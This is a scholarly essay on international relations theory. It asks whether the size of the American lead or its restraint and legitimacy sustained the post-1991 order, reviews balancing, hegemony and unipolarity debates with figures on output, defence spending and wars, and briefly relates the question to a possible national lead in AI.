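# Material power or legitimacy: what held the American-led order together after 1991, and what a lead in AI would rest on

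## The question and the terms it needs

For more than forty years, the United States and the Soviet Union each led a bloc of allies and held the other in check. The dissolution of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left the United States as the only superpower, ahead of every other state in military, economic and technological strength. The United States also kept its old alliances. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which joins the United States and Canada to much of Europe, took in new members even though the Soviet Union, which it was formed to counter, was gone. Scholars of international relations have argued ever since about what held this American-led order together. Some point to the size of the American lead, and others to the alliances, shared rules and self-restraint that made the lead tolerable to other states.

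The American lead was large. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, compared seven major powers in 2006. The United States produced 27.5 per cent of world output at current prices and accounted for 46 per cent of world military spending, while China's shares were 5.5 and 4 per cent. In 2004 the United States spent $75.5 billion on military research and development, while Germany, Japan, France and Britain together spent about $10.5 billion. Defence was not a heavy burden, taking about 4 per cent of American output, compared with an average of nearly 10 per cent between 1950 and 1970.

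### The coalition that did not form

Balance-of-power theory, one of the oldest in the field, implies that other states should resist such a concentration of strength. No world government exists to protect states or enforce their promises, so each must see to its own security. A state that grows far stronger than the rest may mean well today, but the others cannot be sure how it will act under a later government or in a later dispute. They therefore build up their own arms or join forces until they can balance its power. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), cited the reactions to Charles V of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler as examples. He added that the United States would face the same reaction even if it behaved well, because weaker states would still worry about what it might do later.

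Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who gave the theory its modern form, applied it to the new situation in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993). He expected other powers, alone or together, to balance American power. He named three that might become great powers within perhaps ten or twenty years: Japan, China, and either Germany or a unified West European state. Christopher Layne made a similar forecast in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), expecting a world of several great powers to return between 2000 and 2010. Other governments had been warned of American intentions in March 1992, when *The New York Times* reported on a leaked Pentagon planning draft that discussed discouraging advanced industrial states from challenging American leadership. Later drafts dropped the language, though Layne thought the original was a fair guide to official thinking.

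No coalition formed against the United States. In *America Unrivaled*, Ikenberry (2002) described Russian and Chinese leaders who complained about American dominance when they met but took no serious step against it, such as a formal alliance or a joint mobilisation. Germany and Japan, the richest potential members of such a coalition, stayed close to Washington. Ikenberry quoted the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, in whose view many governments in Europe and Asia worried less about an overbearing United States than about one that might drift away.

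"Obviously, these predictions were wrong," Layne wrote in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* in 2006, and he offered three reasons. Second-rank powers had felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had internal problems that limited what they could do. And balancing against a state that already dominates is harder than stopping one that is still rising, a difference that he and Waltz had missed. He still accepted the underlying logic, and he thought that China's rise might be slowly fulfilling the forecast.

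Waltz conceded less. He argued that earlier great wars had left enough great powers standing to form a new balance quickly, whereas the Cold War had left only one. From theory he could predict that a balance would return, but not when. His argument is partly right, since there were plainly few powers that could have formed a coalition in 1991. But a forecast without a date is very hard to refute, and it does little to explain why the calm lasted as long as it did.

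The disagreement is partly about what counts as balancing. Hard balancing means building arms or alliances to offset the military power of the strongest state. Soft balancing means using diplomacy, institutions or economic measures to frustrate that state without confronting it militarily. Layne proposed a third type, "leash-slipping", in which allies who do not fear an American attack build up their forces so that they can follow an independent foreign policy. He argued that scholars who saw no balancing had confused the absence of new great powers with the absence of any effort to offset American strength. That distinction is real, but counting leash-slipping as balancing stretches the term, since almost any ally that buys its own transport aircraft could then qualify. If balancing means only hard balancing by a coalition of major powers, there is little room to dispute that none occurred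 in the 1990s.

### Resources, influence and legitimacy

Most scholars follow Waltz in defining a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the world's resources and is strong in every main element of power: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces, and the competence of its institutions. The second requirement excludes some strong candidates. Japan produced 9.1 per cent of world output in 2006 but spent only about 1 per cent of its own output on defence. Waltz judged in 2000 that the European Union had the people, technology and military means of a great power but lacked the organisation and collective will to use them.

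Unipolarity is a distribution of capabilities with exactly one pole. According to Ikenberry and colleagues, scholars largely agree that the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950, and one by the 1990s. A pole is defined by its capabilities relative to other states, so it can lose its standing without shrinking if others catch up. In the 2011 version of their essay, Ikenberry and colleagues updated the figures to 2009, after the financial crisis, and still counted one pole, although the American share of world output had slipped to 23.3 per cent.

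None of this establishes who follows whom, so Ikenberry and colleagues separate power as resources, meaning what a state has, from power as influence, meaning what it can get others to do. Unipolarity concerns only resources, while hegemony is a relationship in which one state leads and others largely follow. Layne instead includes overwhelming military and economic strength in his definition of hegemony, along with the will to impose order. Keeping hegemony separate from resources works better for an inquiry into causes, because if hegemony includes a huge material lead by definition, it makes no sense to ask whether the lead produced it.

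The two kinds of power tend to go together. Even Layne, who had little sympathy with American primacy, thought that the United States got its way with other states far more often than they got their way with it. But states convert resources into influence imperfectly, and legitimacy may be part of the reason. Legitimacy is the belief, among other governments or their publics, that they ought to accept a state's leading role or a particular rule. It differs from fear of punishment and hope of gain, although any of the three can lead a government to cast the same vote or send the same troops. An observer who sees only the vote will struggle to tell which motive led to it, and this problem recurs throughout the debate.

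The political scientist Martha Finnemore, as summarised by Ikenberry and colleagues, argues that the strongest state must persuade others that its role is legitimate in order to use its resources effectively. Any means of persuading them limits what it can then do. After 1945 the United States chose institutions such as alliances, trade rules and the United Nations. A leader gains authority by keeping to the rules of such institutions, but those rules also make it harder to act alone. On this reasoning, a state could become richer and better armed while its strength became less useful.

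### Three meanings of stability

Much of the literature asks whether the American-led order was "stable", a word that has been used to mean both peaceful and durable. Waltz conflated peace with stability in a 1964 article and said in 1993 that he had been correcting the error ever since. By then he used stability to mean durability. A system of several great powers had lasted about three centuries despite many wars, while the two-power system of the Cold War had kept the peace at its centre but was ending after less than fifty years. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. Even durability is an imprecise term here, because a lead can shrink when other states grow faster, without any of them combining against the leader. Neither claim covers whether other states are willing to do as the leader asks.

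Three outcomes need to be considered separately: no coalition against the leader, no war between great powers, and willing compliance with the leader's wishes. Each has occurred without the other two.

Prussia and its German allies defeated France in 1870–71, and no other great power came to France's aid. The new German Empire then took Alsace and part of Lorraine. It had faced no hostile coalition, but its gains came through a great-power war and without France's consent.

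In 1956 the Soviet Union was at peace with the other great powers, but it faced NATO, a coalition that existed to oppose it, and it kept Hungary in its bloc only by sending in tanks.

In late 1950 the United States had willing followers in Western Europe, whose governments had wanted an American commitment to their defence. It also faced an alliance between the Soviet Union and China, and its soldiers were fighting Chinese soldiers in Korea. (China's rank as a great power was arguable at the time, though not for much longer.)

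After 1991 the United States faced no hostile coalition of major powers and fought no great power, but it could not always get other states to comply. Layne pointed out in 2006 that it had failed to make either North Korea or Iran halt its nuclear programme. According to Ikenberry and colleagues, Stephen Walt and Mastanduno argued that allies could more easily refuse American requests once they no longer needed protection from the Soviet Union. Such refusals can reduce a leader's influence even if no alliance ever forms against it. An ally's refusal is therefore evidence about compliance, but only weak evidence that a coalition will form.

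### Two accounts and one decade

The material account explains the calm after 1991 by the size of the American lead. Governments that disliked American dominance could see how much effort matching it would take, judged that they would probably fail, and accepted it. Wohlforth's argument that unipolarity is durable is a version of this account. On this view, the order should hold as long as the gap stays wide and the United States stays engaged abroad, whether or not other governments think the order is legitimate.

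On the legitimacy account, the order held because of how the United States used its lead. Strategic restraint is a powerful state's choice to limit how it uses its power in return for lasting cooperation. Ikenberry has argued that by working through alliances and institutions that gave others a voice, Washington made its dominance acceptable to states that might otherwise have resisted it. Those states had less to fear from American power and more to lose by breaking with Washington. Without that restraint, they would have less reason to cooperate, even if the United States remained just as strong.

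Few scholars hold either view in pure form. Layne observed that many supporters of American primacy also warned of a backlash if Washington used its power without restraint. Still, the pure forms show what evidence would distinguish the two views.

| Situation | Expected if the size of the lead is what matters | Expected if restraint and consent are what matter |
|---|---|---|
| Large lead, restraint kept | Calm | Calm |
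| Large lead, restraint abandoned | Calm, with grumbling | Growing resistance |
| Small lead, restraint kept | Balancing becomes feasible and likely | Cooperation continues |
| Small lead, restraint abandoned | Resistance | Resistance |

The 1990s belong in the top row. The American lead was growing. By Ikenberry's figures, the American economy grew by 27 per cent between 1990 and 1998, the European Union's by 15 and Japan's by 9. Restraint was also high, at least by the standard of earlier dominant states. The United States annexed none of its rivals' territory, generally defended existing borders and kept its allies inside institutions where they could argue with it. Both accounts predict calm under these conditions, and calm followed, so we cannot use the decade alone to decide between them.

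Some scholars would dispute how restrained the United States was. Waltz thought it had shown little restraint in Central America, where no other power could check it, and he regarded NATO's expansion as the usual conduct of an unchecked state. If he was right, the calm of the 1990s somewhat supports the material account. But the disagreement is partly about how to judge restraint. A government can be high-handed in Panama and still consult Germany, and the theory had predicted resistance from the major powers.

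Power and restraint may also affect each other. A very strong state can more easily be generous, and allies who trust it add bases, money and markets to its strength. But Robert Jervis, writing in the collection that Ikenberry and colleagues introduced, argued that the leading state has strong incentives to remake the world, because no rival can stop it and its interests and fears grow with its power. A lead might therefore sustain restraint for a time and later erode it. Separating the two causes requires cases in which one changed while the other stayed roughly the same.

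Artificial intelligence (AI) reopens the question because one state could, within a few years, gain a large lead in the most capable systems and in the chips, electricity and skilled people behind them. That lead could come without the alliances that accompanied the American lead after 1991, so other states would face a wide gap in power that they had never agreed to.

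## The case that the size of the lead kept the peace

The American political scientist William Wohlforth gave the best-known version of the material account in 1999, when most of his colleagues expected American primacy to be brief and dangerous. He developed the argument in a 2002 chapter of the collection Ikenberry edited.

### Why a coalition would fail

According to this argument, a government will join a coalition against the strongest state only if it expects more security, status or prosperity than it would get by standing aside or by siding with that state for safety or gain (bandwagoning). The larger the strongest state's share of total power, the more resources a coalition needs to match it. Past some threshold the effort required becomes prohibitive, and Wohlforth reserved the word "unipolar" for systems beyond that point. Further growth in the leader's power then makes the order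 more settled, because resistance looks even more hopeless.

Military budgets in the late 1990s show little sign of the growing alarm at American power that balance-of-power theorists expected. In constant 1998 dollars, German spending slipped from $34 billion in 1996 to $33 billion in 2000, while Japanese spending rose from $37 billion to $38 billion. China's grew by about half, but only to $23 billion, when the United States was spending $281 billion. These budgets fit the argument that balancing against the United States would have cost too much, although governments that trusted Washington would also have kept their spending flat.

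Defining unipolarity by the threshold risks circularity, because if a coalition did form, a defender of the theory could reply that the leader had never passed the threshold. Wohlforth needed a benchmark that did not depend on the outcome, so he used Napoleonic France, which in his view passed the threshold for a few years with a much smaller share of the power in its system than the United States had. By his figures, the United States accounted for 43 per cent of the economic output of the seven strongest states, 55 per cent of their defence spending and half of their research and development. The comparison makes it likely that the American lead was large enough, but it does not show how far that lead could shrink before it became too small.

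Once the leader's advantage passes the threshold, other governments stop competing for first place, because none can base its policy on the hope of winning a war or a long rivalry against the leader. Few will risk provoking it. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), accepts this part of the argument but rejects the conclusion that a unipolar world is peaceful. Wohlforth later added that a clear ranking reduces quarrels over status, though he admitted that the pursuit of status is hard to separate from a government's other aims.

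Second-rank powers also gain from good relations with the leader, because they can rely on its alliances for protection and spend less on arms. The leader has reason to protect them, since doing so keeps local rivalries from growing into military competition among major powers. Because the side the leader backs in a dispute will probably win, fewer governments have an incentive to start one.

Even states that wanted a counterweight would struggle to organise one. A restored balance would protect every state, including those that had contributed nothing, so each would prefer to free-ride on the others' efforts. An alliance strong enough to face the United States would also need firm commitments from every member, which would limit their freedom. Russia, for example, might have to risk war over a Chinese territorial dispute in which it had no stake.

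Geography makes it even harder to balance the United States. Two oceans separate it from the other major powers, all of which lie in or around Eurasia. Armies find it hard to take and hold territory far from home, so governments usually worry more about their neighbours than about a stronger but distant power. If China builds ships and missiles to offset the American navy, Japan and India will feel the effect long before the United States does, and they can respond by arming, allying with each other or turning to Washington. A state that tries to balance the United States may thus provoke a coalition against itself. Wohlforth thought that distance made American power less threatening "regardless of U.S. intentions or institutions".

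The claim that America's distance reassures other states is the most persuasive part of the argument, but the United States also keeps troops and aircraft in Germany, Japan and other allied countries. Their governments let those forces in and could ask them to leave. Distance therefore reassures other states partly because American forces on their soil are there by invitation, and the material account does not explain that invitation by distance alone.

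Wohlforth treated legitimacy largely as a product of the lead. States normally try to raise the prestige of whatever they are good at. A rich country with a small army, for example, will argue that armies matter less than they used to. When the leader is ahead in every field, such claims persuade few people, and other states accept its special role more easily. On this reasoning, a leader that loses goodwill through an unpopular policy can expect to recover it as long as the lead survives. But prestige differs from consent, because a government can concede that the United States ranks first in everything and still deny that it has any right to decide for others.

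Wohlforth argued that American primacy could survive without nuclear weapons, democracy, modern international institutions or the protection of two oceans, as long as the United States had a somewhat larger lead over its rivals than Napoleon's France had over its own. If he was right, restraint may have made the order more pleasant without being necessary to hold it together.

### The arithmetic of a coalition

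The totals below add up the 2006 figures that Ikenberry and colleagues collected for the seven major powers, as a rough check on whether a coalition was out of reach.

| Group in 2006 | Output at current prices ($ trillion) | Defence spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.2 | 528.6 |
| China and Russia | 3.6 | 84.2 |
| Japan, Germany, France and Britain | 11.9 | 193.0 |
| All six other powers | 15.5 | 277.2 |

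The United States spent nearly twice as much on its military as the other six combined. But military spending reflects what governments chose to spend, and the size of their economies is a better guide to what they could have spent. The six had a larger combined economy than the United States. They spent about 1.8 per cent of their joint output on defence, and could have matched the American budget by raising that to 3.4 per cent, a smaller share than the roughly 4 per cent the United States was spending.

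To match American spending on their own, China and Russia would have had to devote almost 15 per cent of their output to defence. Adjusting for what money buys in each country narrows the gap, but their combined share of world output is still 12.8 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent for the United States.

More than three-quarters of the six powers' output came from Japan, Germany, France and Britain, all of them American allies. The United States therefore led a group that produced about seven times as much as China and Russia combined. If the four allies had sided with China and Russia instead, the six together would have had a larger economy than the United States.

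The size of the lead can therefore explain why China and Russia did not form a serious counterweight, but it does not by itself explain why the four allies stayed with Washington, because the lead was economically insurmountable only while they stayed.

One good reply from defenders of the material account is that adding up the members' budgets overstates a coalition's strength. The members buy different equipment, are reluctant to give up command of their forces, and need years to turn money into usable strength. Wohlforth considered alliances much less effective than single states at producing power and using it abroad.

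The other reply is that the six had reasons to distrust one another. Japan would have had to rely on China, and Germany's neighbours would have had to welcome a heavily armed Germany. American protection spared them these choices. This explanation is material, but it depends more on geography and mutual suspicion than on the size of the American lead. It also assumes that the allies did not expect the United States to exploit them, which involves some judgement about American restraint.

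More recent figures make the allies' choice even more important. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the US State Department, cited International Monetary Fund figures in a response published alongside Shifrinson (2023) in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* in *Foreign Affairs*. They put American output at $26.9 trillion, China's at $19.4 trillion and the European Union's at $17.8 trillion. China's economy had grown from about a fifth the size of the American economy in 2006 to 72 per cent. The European Union's output was more than twice the remaining gap between them.

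The military lead had held up better. Slaughter put Chinese defence spending at $242 billion in 2022 and that of 26 EU members at about $214 billion in 2021. The United States was spending roughly three times as much as its nearest competitor, so it still outspent the two combined. The comparison with 2006 is only approximate, since the European figures cover many smaller states and leave out Britain. Even so, the United States could no longer count on economic size alone to discourage China, let alone China and Europe together.

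### What Brooks and Wohlforth changed

Wohlforth extended and revised the argument with Stephen Brooks. The 1999 version was chiefly about hard balancing. In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Brooks and Wohlforth considered other constraints that scholars expected the United States to face, including soft balancing, economic interdependence, international institutions and legitimacy. They concluded that these restricted American security policy far less than most theorists supposed. They held this view despite the diplomatic opposition to the Iraq War, which some scholars had classed as soft balancing.

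The broader claim is harder to defend than the original. Cost explains well why no one built a rival to the American navy, but not why a government would vote with Washington, open a base or send troops, because governments can often refuse such requests with little consequence. States that have little reason to fight the leader may also have little reason to help it. The absence of a hostile coalition therefore can't establish that legitimacy is a weak constraint. That would require evidence that the leader gets roughly as much help without it.

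In 2016, when China's rise had become the pressing issue, Brooks and Wohlforth argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century* that counting poles was the wrong way to track it. The count stays at one until it jumps to two, so it gives no warning of a change under way. Scholars had made this mistake with the Soviet Union. The usual indexes of national power did not reflect the growing importance of advanced technology, and in 1989 Waltz still expected the Cold War to last as long as the two-power structure that had produced it.

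Brooks and Wohlforth placed China above Germany, Japan and Russia but far below the United States. Earlier challengers had been closer to the leading state in technology and had a much smaller military gap to close. Converting wealth into military power had also become harder. In the middle of the twentieth century, a state could build considerable military power by putting more labour and raw materials into heavy industry. The Soviet Union found that this no longer worked by the end of the century.

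This revision removes much of the reason to worry about China's economic growth. If output converts slowly into military strength, an economy 72 per cent as large as the American one does not give China 72 per cent of American power. But the same reasoning makes America's allies more valuable, because they have the advanced industries that a Chinese-led coalition would need. In the tables that Ikenberry and colleagues compiled, an hour of work produced $49 of output in France and $44 in Germany, compared with $48.30 in the United States. Giving more weight to technology therefore makes the American position against China look stronger, but also more dependent on which side Europe and Japan take.

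Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, accepted that the American position had weakened, citing failed interventions, a financial crisis, political polarisation at home and China's continued ascent. But they denied that the world had become bipolar or multipolar. They argued that, of the possible contenders other than China, India was too poor and the rest had too few people. Before 1945, one great power could upset the balance overnight by changing sides. The important alliances now mostly tied smaller states to Washington, so no single defection would matter as much.

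That last point is correct, and it helps explain why no ally would want to defect first, but it does not cover several leaving together. Part of the original forecast has also not held. In 1999 Wohlforth expected that for many decades no state could challenge the United States in any of the underlying elements of power. By 2021 China produced about 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods, according to Chinese statistics that the retired Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan cited in his response to the 2023 essay.

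### The wars that continued

Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, raised a different objection to Wohlforth's claim that unipolarity is peaceful. He pointed to the wars the United States had fought since the Cold War, counting four against other states: over Kuwait in 1991, over Kosovo in 1999, in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003. The country was at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years from 1990 to 2011.

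Monteiro counted "great-power years", one for each great power in each year. Great powers spent 18 per cent of those years at war between 1816 and 1945, and 16 per cent between 1946 and 1989. From 1990 to 2011, the United States was the only great power, and it spent 59 per cent of those years at war.

He traced these wars to the lack of a second superpower. During the Cold War, a small state in a dispute with Washington could seek Moscow's support, and the dispute became part of the contest between the two blocs. After 1991, such a state had no comparable sponsor. If it distrusted American intentions, it could give in or try to build enough military strength to protect itself, and American opposition to the build-up could lead to war.

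Monteiro argued that this could happen even if Washington only wanted to keep things as they were, because the small state could not be sure of that. A leader that tried to change borders, alignments or the balance of power in its own favour would face similar wars. If it withdrew from the world instead, the other major powers would be free to fight one another.

The mechanism is plausible, but the comparison between periods depends heavily on how one counts.

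| | 1816–1945 | 1946–1989 | 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Wars per 100 calendar years | 25.4 | 6.8 | 18.2 |

The first three rows give Monteiro's data, and the last divides the same wars by calendar years. Several great powers existed at once before 1945, so each calendar year counted as several great-power years, which lowers Monteiro's rate for that period. By the calendar, a war involving a great power occurred about once every four years before 1945, once every fifteen years during the Cold War and once every five or six years afterwards. On that measure, unipolarity looks more violent than the Cold War but less violent than the period before 1945. Monteiro's rate is the better guide to how often a leading state will fight, and the calendar rate to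 how often such wars will occur. Afghanistan and Iraq account for eleven of the thirteen war years he counts under unipolarity, which is a narrow base for a general law.

Wohlforth (2012) praised Monteiro's theory but rejected his measure as "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". Most of the deaths and costs came from fighting insurgents after the initial invasions, and Wohlforth doubted that a theory of relations between states explained those long campaigns. He also argued that the period since 1990 was the most peaceful since the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed or any individual's chance of dying in organised violence. He wrote this a decade before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and even if he was right about those two decades, other things, such as nuclear weapons, could have caused the decline in violence.

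In the same review, Wohlforth conceded that his earlier work had covered only conflict among major powers. He also accepted that the size of the American lead did not fully explain why those powers so rarely fought, and that a complete explanation had to include Washington's choice to provide security in the most important regions. This weakens the material account, because a security guarantee is a policy, and a leading state can abandon it without losing any power.

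In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro (2014) argued that American preponderance could last in a nuclear world, though with frequent wars, as long as the United States stayed militarily engaged and accommodated the economic growth of its main competitors, especially China. Allowing a rival to grow rich is a form of restraint, so even this argument, which starts from military power, depends partly on how the leader behaves.

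### Late balancing and the 2023 dispute

If China's rise was slowly fulfilling the old forecast, as Layne suspected, then balancing was only delayed. Growth alone is weak evidence for this, since China would have wanted to become richer whatever the United States did. The conventional and nuclear forces it has since built are better evidence.

But a Chinese build-up also fits Wohlforth's theory. If a large enough gap makes balancing too expensive, balancing should become affordable again as the gap shrinks. We therefore cannot tell from the build-up whether cost had held China back or whether China had just needed time.

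The behaviour of American allies is more informative. If Germany or France held back from balancing against the United States because it was too difficult or risky, the temptation should have grown as China became a stronger potential partner. If they still prefer the United States, they must have other reasons. For Japan, fear of China may be reason enough. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* denies that balance-of-power theory applies to every kind of international system. On that view, the absence of a coalition against the United States never needed a special explanation.

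Joshua Shifrinson, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in 2023 that unipolarity had already ended. He wrote that Brooks and Wohlforth set the bar for a pole too high by requiring rough equality with the strongest state. Historians count Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union as poles, although each was far weaker than the leading power of its time. By his standard, a pole needs enough strength to influence other leading states' decisions and to perform well in a war against them. It can do that with large quantities of technology that is good but not the best, which China already had.

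Slaughter objected that Brooks and Wohlforth counted only states and so left out the European Union. The Union has a common currency, makes law and runs its own trade sanctions, but its members still control their armies. Kausikan argued that influence now comes as much from controlling important resources or markets as from military size. He expected American allies to seek more autonomy because they could no longer trust Washington as they once had. Both points concern whether the United States could get what it wanted, but neither shows that a military coalition had become feasible.

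Shifrinson has the stronger argument about whether China counts as a pole, since it has a serious claim even by Waltz's demanding definition. Toft (2025) likewise judges that the system is most likely moving away from unipolarity, while noting that scholars still dispute this. But the material account depends on whether the American lead is large enough to make an opposing coalition too difficult to attempt, and it can be that large even when another country is a pole by Shifrinson's standard.

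Shifrinson took Washington's efforts to enlist India, Japan and other Asian states against China as a sign that it could no longer dominate alone. Those efforts also fit Wohlforth's argument about geography, which implies that China's neighbours would turn to a distant power for help. Both readings can be true, since the United States may need its partners more than it did in the 1990s, and the partners may have stronger reasons of their own to cooperate.

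### If the leader drops its restraint

Walt (2008), in *Alliances in a Unipolar World*, urged scholars to separate the effects of unipolarity itself from the peculiarities of the United States and the policies of particular presidents. If Washington overrode its allies' objections, broke agreements and used threats to extract concessions, but kept the same lead in power, the obstacles to a coalition against it would remain. Oceans would still separate it from the other major powers, each ally would still prefer to leave the balancing to others, and Japan would still be next to China. On the material account, we should expect complaints, delay and hard bargaining, but no hard balancing by a group of major powers. Some allies might concede more than before, since they would have no better alternative.

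The prediction changes if the United States also withdraws its protection. How a leader treats its allies is separate from whether it defends them, and Wohlforth saw the greater danger in disengagement. Allies that lost their protector would have to arm against their own neighbours, and wars between major powers would become possible again. A jump in German or Japanese defence spending after an American threat to leave would therefore be consistent with the material account. It would count heavily against the account if Germany, Japan, France and Britain began to pool their forces with one another or with China to offset American power while the United States still protected them and its lead was undiminished.

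## The case that restraint and legitimacy kept the peace

America's rich allies are the hardest case for the material account to explain. John Ikenberry, an American political scientist, developed his theory largely to explain why they stayed close to the United States after the Soviet threat ended.

### The bargain

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) begins with a state that has just won a major war and has far more power than any other. It can press its advantage in every dispute, withdraw and leave the others to themselves, or try to build a lasting order that they will accept. Building such an order is hard because weaker states fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them.

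The bargain he describes addresses both fears. The leader gives up some immediate gains and accepts limits on how it uses its strength. In return, the others accept its leadership and join institutions whose rules suit it. The leader then doesn't have to force them to comply, and if the rules last, they will keep serving its interests after its advantage has shrunk. The others gain some protection against the worst a dominant state could do to them.

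Ikenberry argues that a very wide gap in power makes it dangerous for weaker states to wait, even though they might get better terms from a leader in decline, because the risks of domination and abandonment are greatest when the gap is wide. A wide gap also leaves the leader rich enough to forgo short-term gains. He therefore thinks power and institutions should not be treated as rival explanations, because the gap creates the problem and institutions are one way to solve it. This makes his theory harder to separate from Wohlforth's than it first appears.

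The bargain also faces a commitment problem. A deal that would benefit both sides can fail because one side cannot prove that it will keep its word. A promise of restraint is easy to make, and the strongest state can most easily break it. Ikenberry gave two reasons why other governments might still believe an American promise.

One source of restraint is the binding institution, an alliance or rule-making body that makes it harder for any state, including the strongest, to act alone. NATO's members, for example, plan and train together and place their officers in a joint command. Over time, ministries, armed forces and companies come to depend on such arrangements, which makes them harder to replace. Other theorists had seen institutions mainly as contracts that help governments share information and detect cheating. Ikenberry thought the rich democracies had moved well beyond such contracts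 and had so many ties that occasional cheating would do little damage.

Another reason to trust American restraint is the openness of American politics. *Strategic Reactions to American Preeminence* (Ikenberry, 2003), a paper for the US National Intelligence Council, points to the separation of powers, an active press and competition between parties, which make it harder for one leader to change policy abruptly. Foreign governments also keep representatives in Washington who can argue their case before officials decide. Ikenberry calls these openings "voice opportunities". An autocrat can promise restraint too, but outsiders learn less about how he reaches decisions, and fewer people at home can stop him from changing his mind.

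Openness is a real advantage, but a weaker guarantee than Ikenberry suggested. It helps allies see a change in American policy coming but doesn't prevent one. An election can bring in a president who dislikes the bargain, and American presidents have wide freedom in foreign policy. The Senate's approval of a treaty reassures an ally less if it doubts that the president would honour it.

Ikenberry compares a restrained order to a constitutional democracy, where the losers of an election accept the result because the winners cannot take everything and their victory may not last. Such orders, he writes, "limit the returns to power". He argued that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO at the end of the Cold War partly because Western institutions made it less likely that Western governments would exploit Soviet weakness. But the Soviet economy was failing and Moscow had few good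 ways to stop unification, so the case fits his theory but gives it little independent support.

*Power and liberal order* (Ikenberry, 2005) divides the American-led order into two bargains. In the "realist" bargain, the United States offers protection and access to its markets and technology, and its partners offer diplomatic, economic and logistical support. In the "liberal" bargain, the partners accept American leadership, and the United States plays by shared rules and consults them. Only the liberal bargain depends on restraint. A government that badly needed American protection might stay loyal to a high-handed United States as long as its troops remained. The survival of the alliances after 1991 is therefore good evidence that allies valued them, but it does not show which bargain they valued.

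### Fear, advantage and belief

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd asks why states follow rules that no world government can enforce. He distinguishes coercion (fear of punishment), self-interest (hope of gain) and legitimacy (belief in the rule). He treats these as pure types that are usually mixed in practice.

A state that complies out of fear or self-interest weighs gains against losses. Coercion leaves it worse off than it was before the threat, while self-interested compliance leaves it better off than any other available course would, even if a stronger state has already closed off some of the alternatives. Legitimacy changes what the state wants. Once a government sees a rule as part of its own interests, it complies out of habit, and breaking the rule takes special thought.

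Coercion, self-interest and legitimacy also differ in the effort they require. A leader that relies on coercion has to keep watch constantly, and each use of force breeds resentment that makes voluntary compliance less likely. Self-interest needs less policing, but partners keep recalculating and will leave for a better arrangement, so the order can change abruptly when the benefits change. Legitimacy takes a lot of effort to establish but less to maintain.

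By these definitions, most of Ikenberry's bargain is self-interest. The allies keep to it because it serves them better than resisting or standing alone, and institutions help by making future benefits more certain. Ikenberry also makes the separate claim that the order is legitimate, and many allies may have come to believe in it. Allies acting only from self-interest would stop helping a leader that treated them badly once helping no longer served them, while allies who believed in the rules might go on defending them, even against the leader. Hurd observes that convictions about legitimacy can lead to disobedience as well as obedience.

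Hurd considered trying to tell these motives apart by counting how often states comply, asking leaders for their reasons, studying their excuses when they break a rule, and watching who helps an institution in trouble. He thought none of these methods was conclusive. Any of the three motives could produce a high rate of compliance, and leaders have reasons to distort their accounts. Excuses are perhaps more revealing, because a government that thought only force mattered would have little need to make them. But excuses are easy to make, so they show that a government cares what others think, but not how much. Hurd concluded that scholars have no better grounds for assuming coercion by default than for assuming legitimacy.

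The political scientist David Lake treats authority as an exchange. In *Regional hierarchy authority and local international order*, he argues that the dominant state provides a social order that weaker states value, and that they give compliance and legitimacy in return. In *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007), he describes weaker states as trading some sovereignty for protection, which would explain his finding that they spend a smaller share of their output on defence.

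Lake also offers a reason why one state's acceptance of a leader should encourage another's. A leader can provide order more efficiently to a whole region than to a single country, and each neighbour that recognises its authority strengthens its standing with the rest. If he is right, one important ally's withdrawal could also make it easier for others to leave. The exchange further implies that a leader could not rely on keeping the rules if it stopped providing security, because its followers accepted its authority in return for that security.

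### The uses and costs of hypocrisy

Ikenberry presents institutions mainly as a strategy that the leader chooses. Finnemore (2008) focuses more on what happens to the leader afterwards. In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, she asks why a sole superpower so often fails to get its way, and answers with three social mechanisms: legitimation, institutionalisation and hypocrisy.

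When a leading state seeks legitimacy for its power, it gives other states some control over that power, because only they can grant their approval. Institutions limit the leader further, since laws and organisations develop an internal logic that even their founder finds hard to control. Ikenberry and colleagues cite the dispute over the International Criminal Court, in which some American allies tried to bring the United States under a common rule while Washington tried to stay exempt. The allies were holding the United States to the kind of rule-based order it had spent decades promoting, and were in no sense balancing American military power.

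Hypocrisy follows from the other two mechanisms. When a leader justifies its power by principles, those principles will sometimes conflict with its interests. It can then drop the principle, sacrifice the interest, or keep praising the principle while quietly breaking it.

A *Foreign Affairs* essay by Finnemore and the political scientist Henry Farrell, reproduced in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (Farrell 2013), explains why quietly breaching a principle often works. The United States had pressed other countries to give up nuclear weapons while tacitly accepting Israel's and agreeing to civilian nuclear cooperation with India, which had built its own outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Applying the principle consistently would have damaged relations with two important partners, and abandoning it would have weakened the case against everyone else's weapons.

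According to Farrell and Finnemore, allies usually let such inconsistencies pass because they benefit from the wider order, fear that public criticism would push Washington towards openly selfish policies, and know that the United States can retaliate. They therefore complain in private. Rivals such as China and Russia do criticise the United States publicly, but few governments see them as models of principle.

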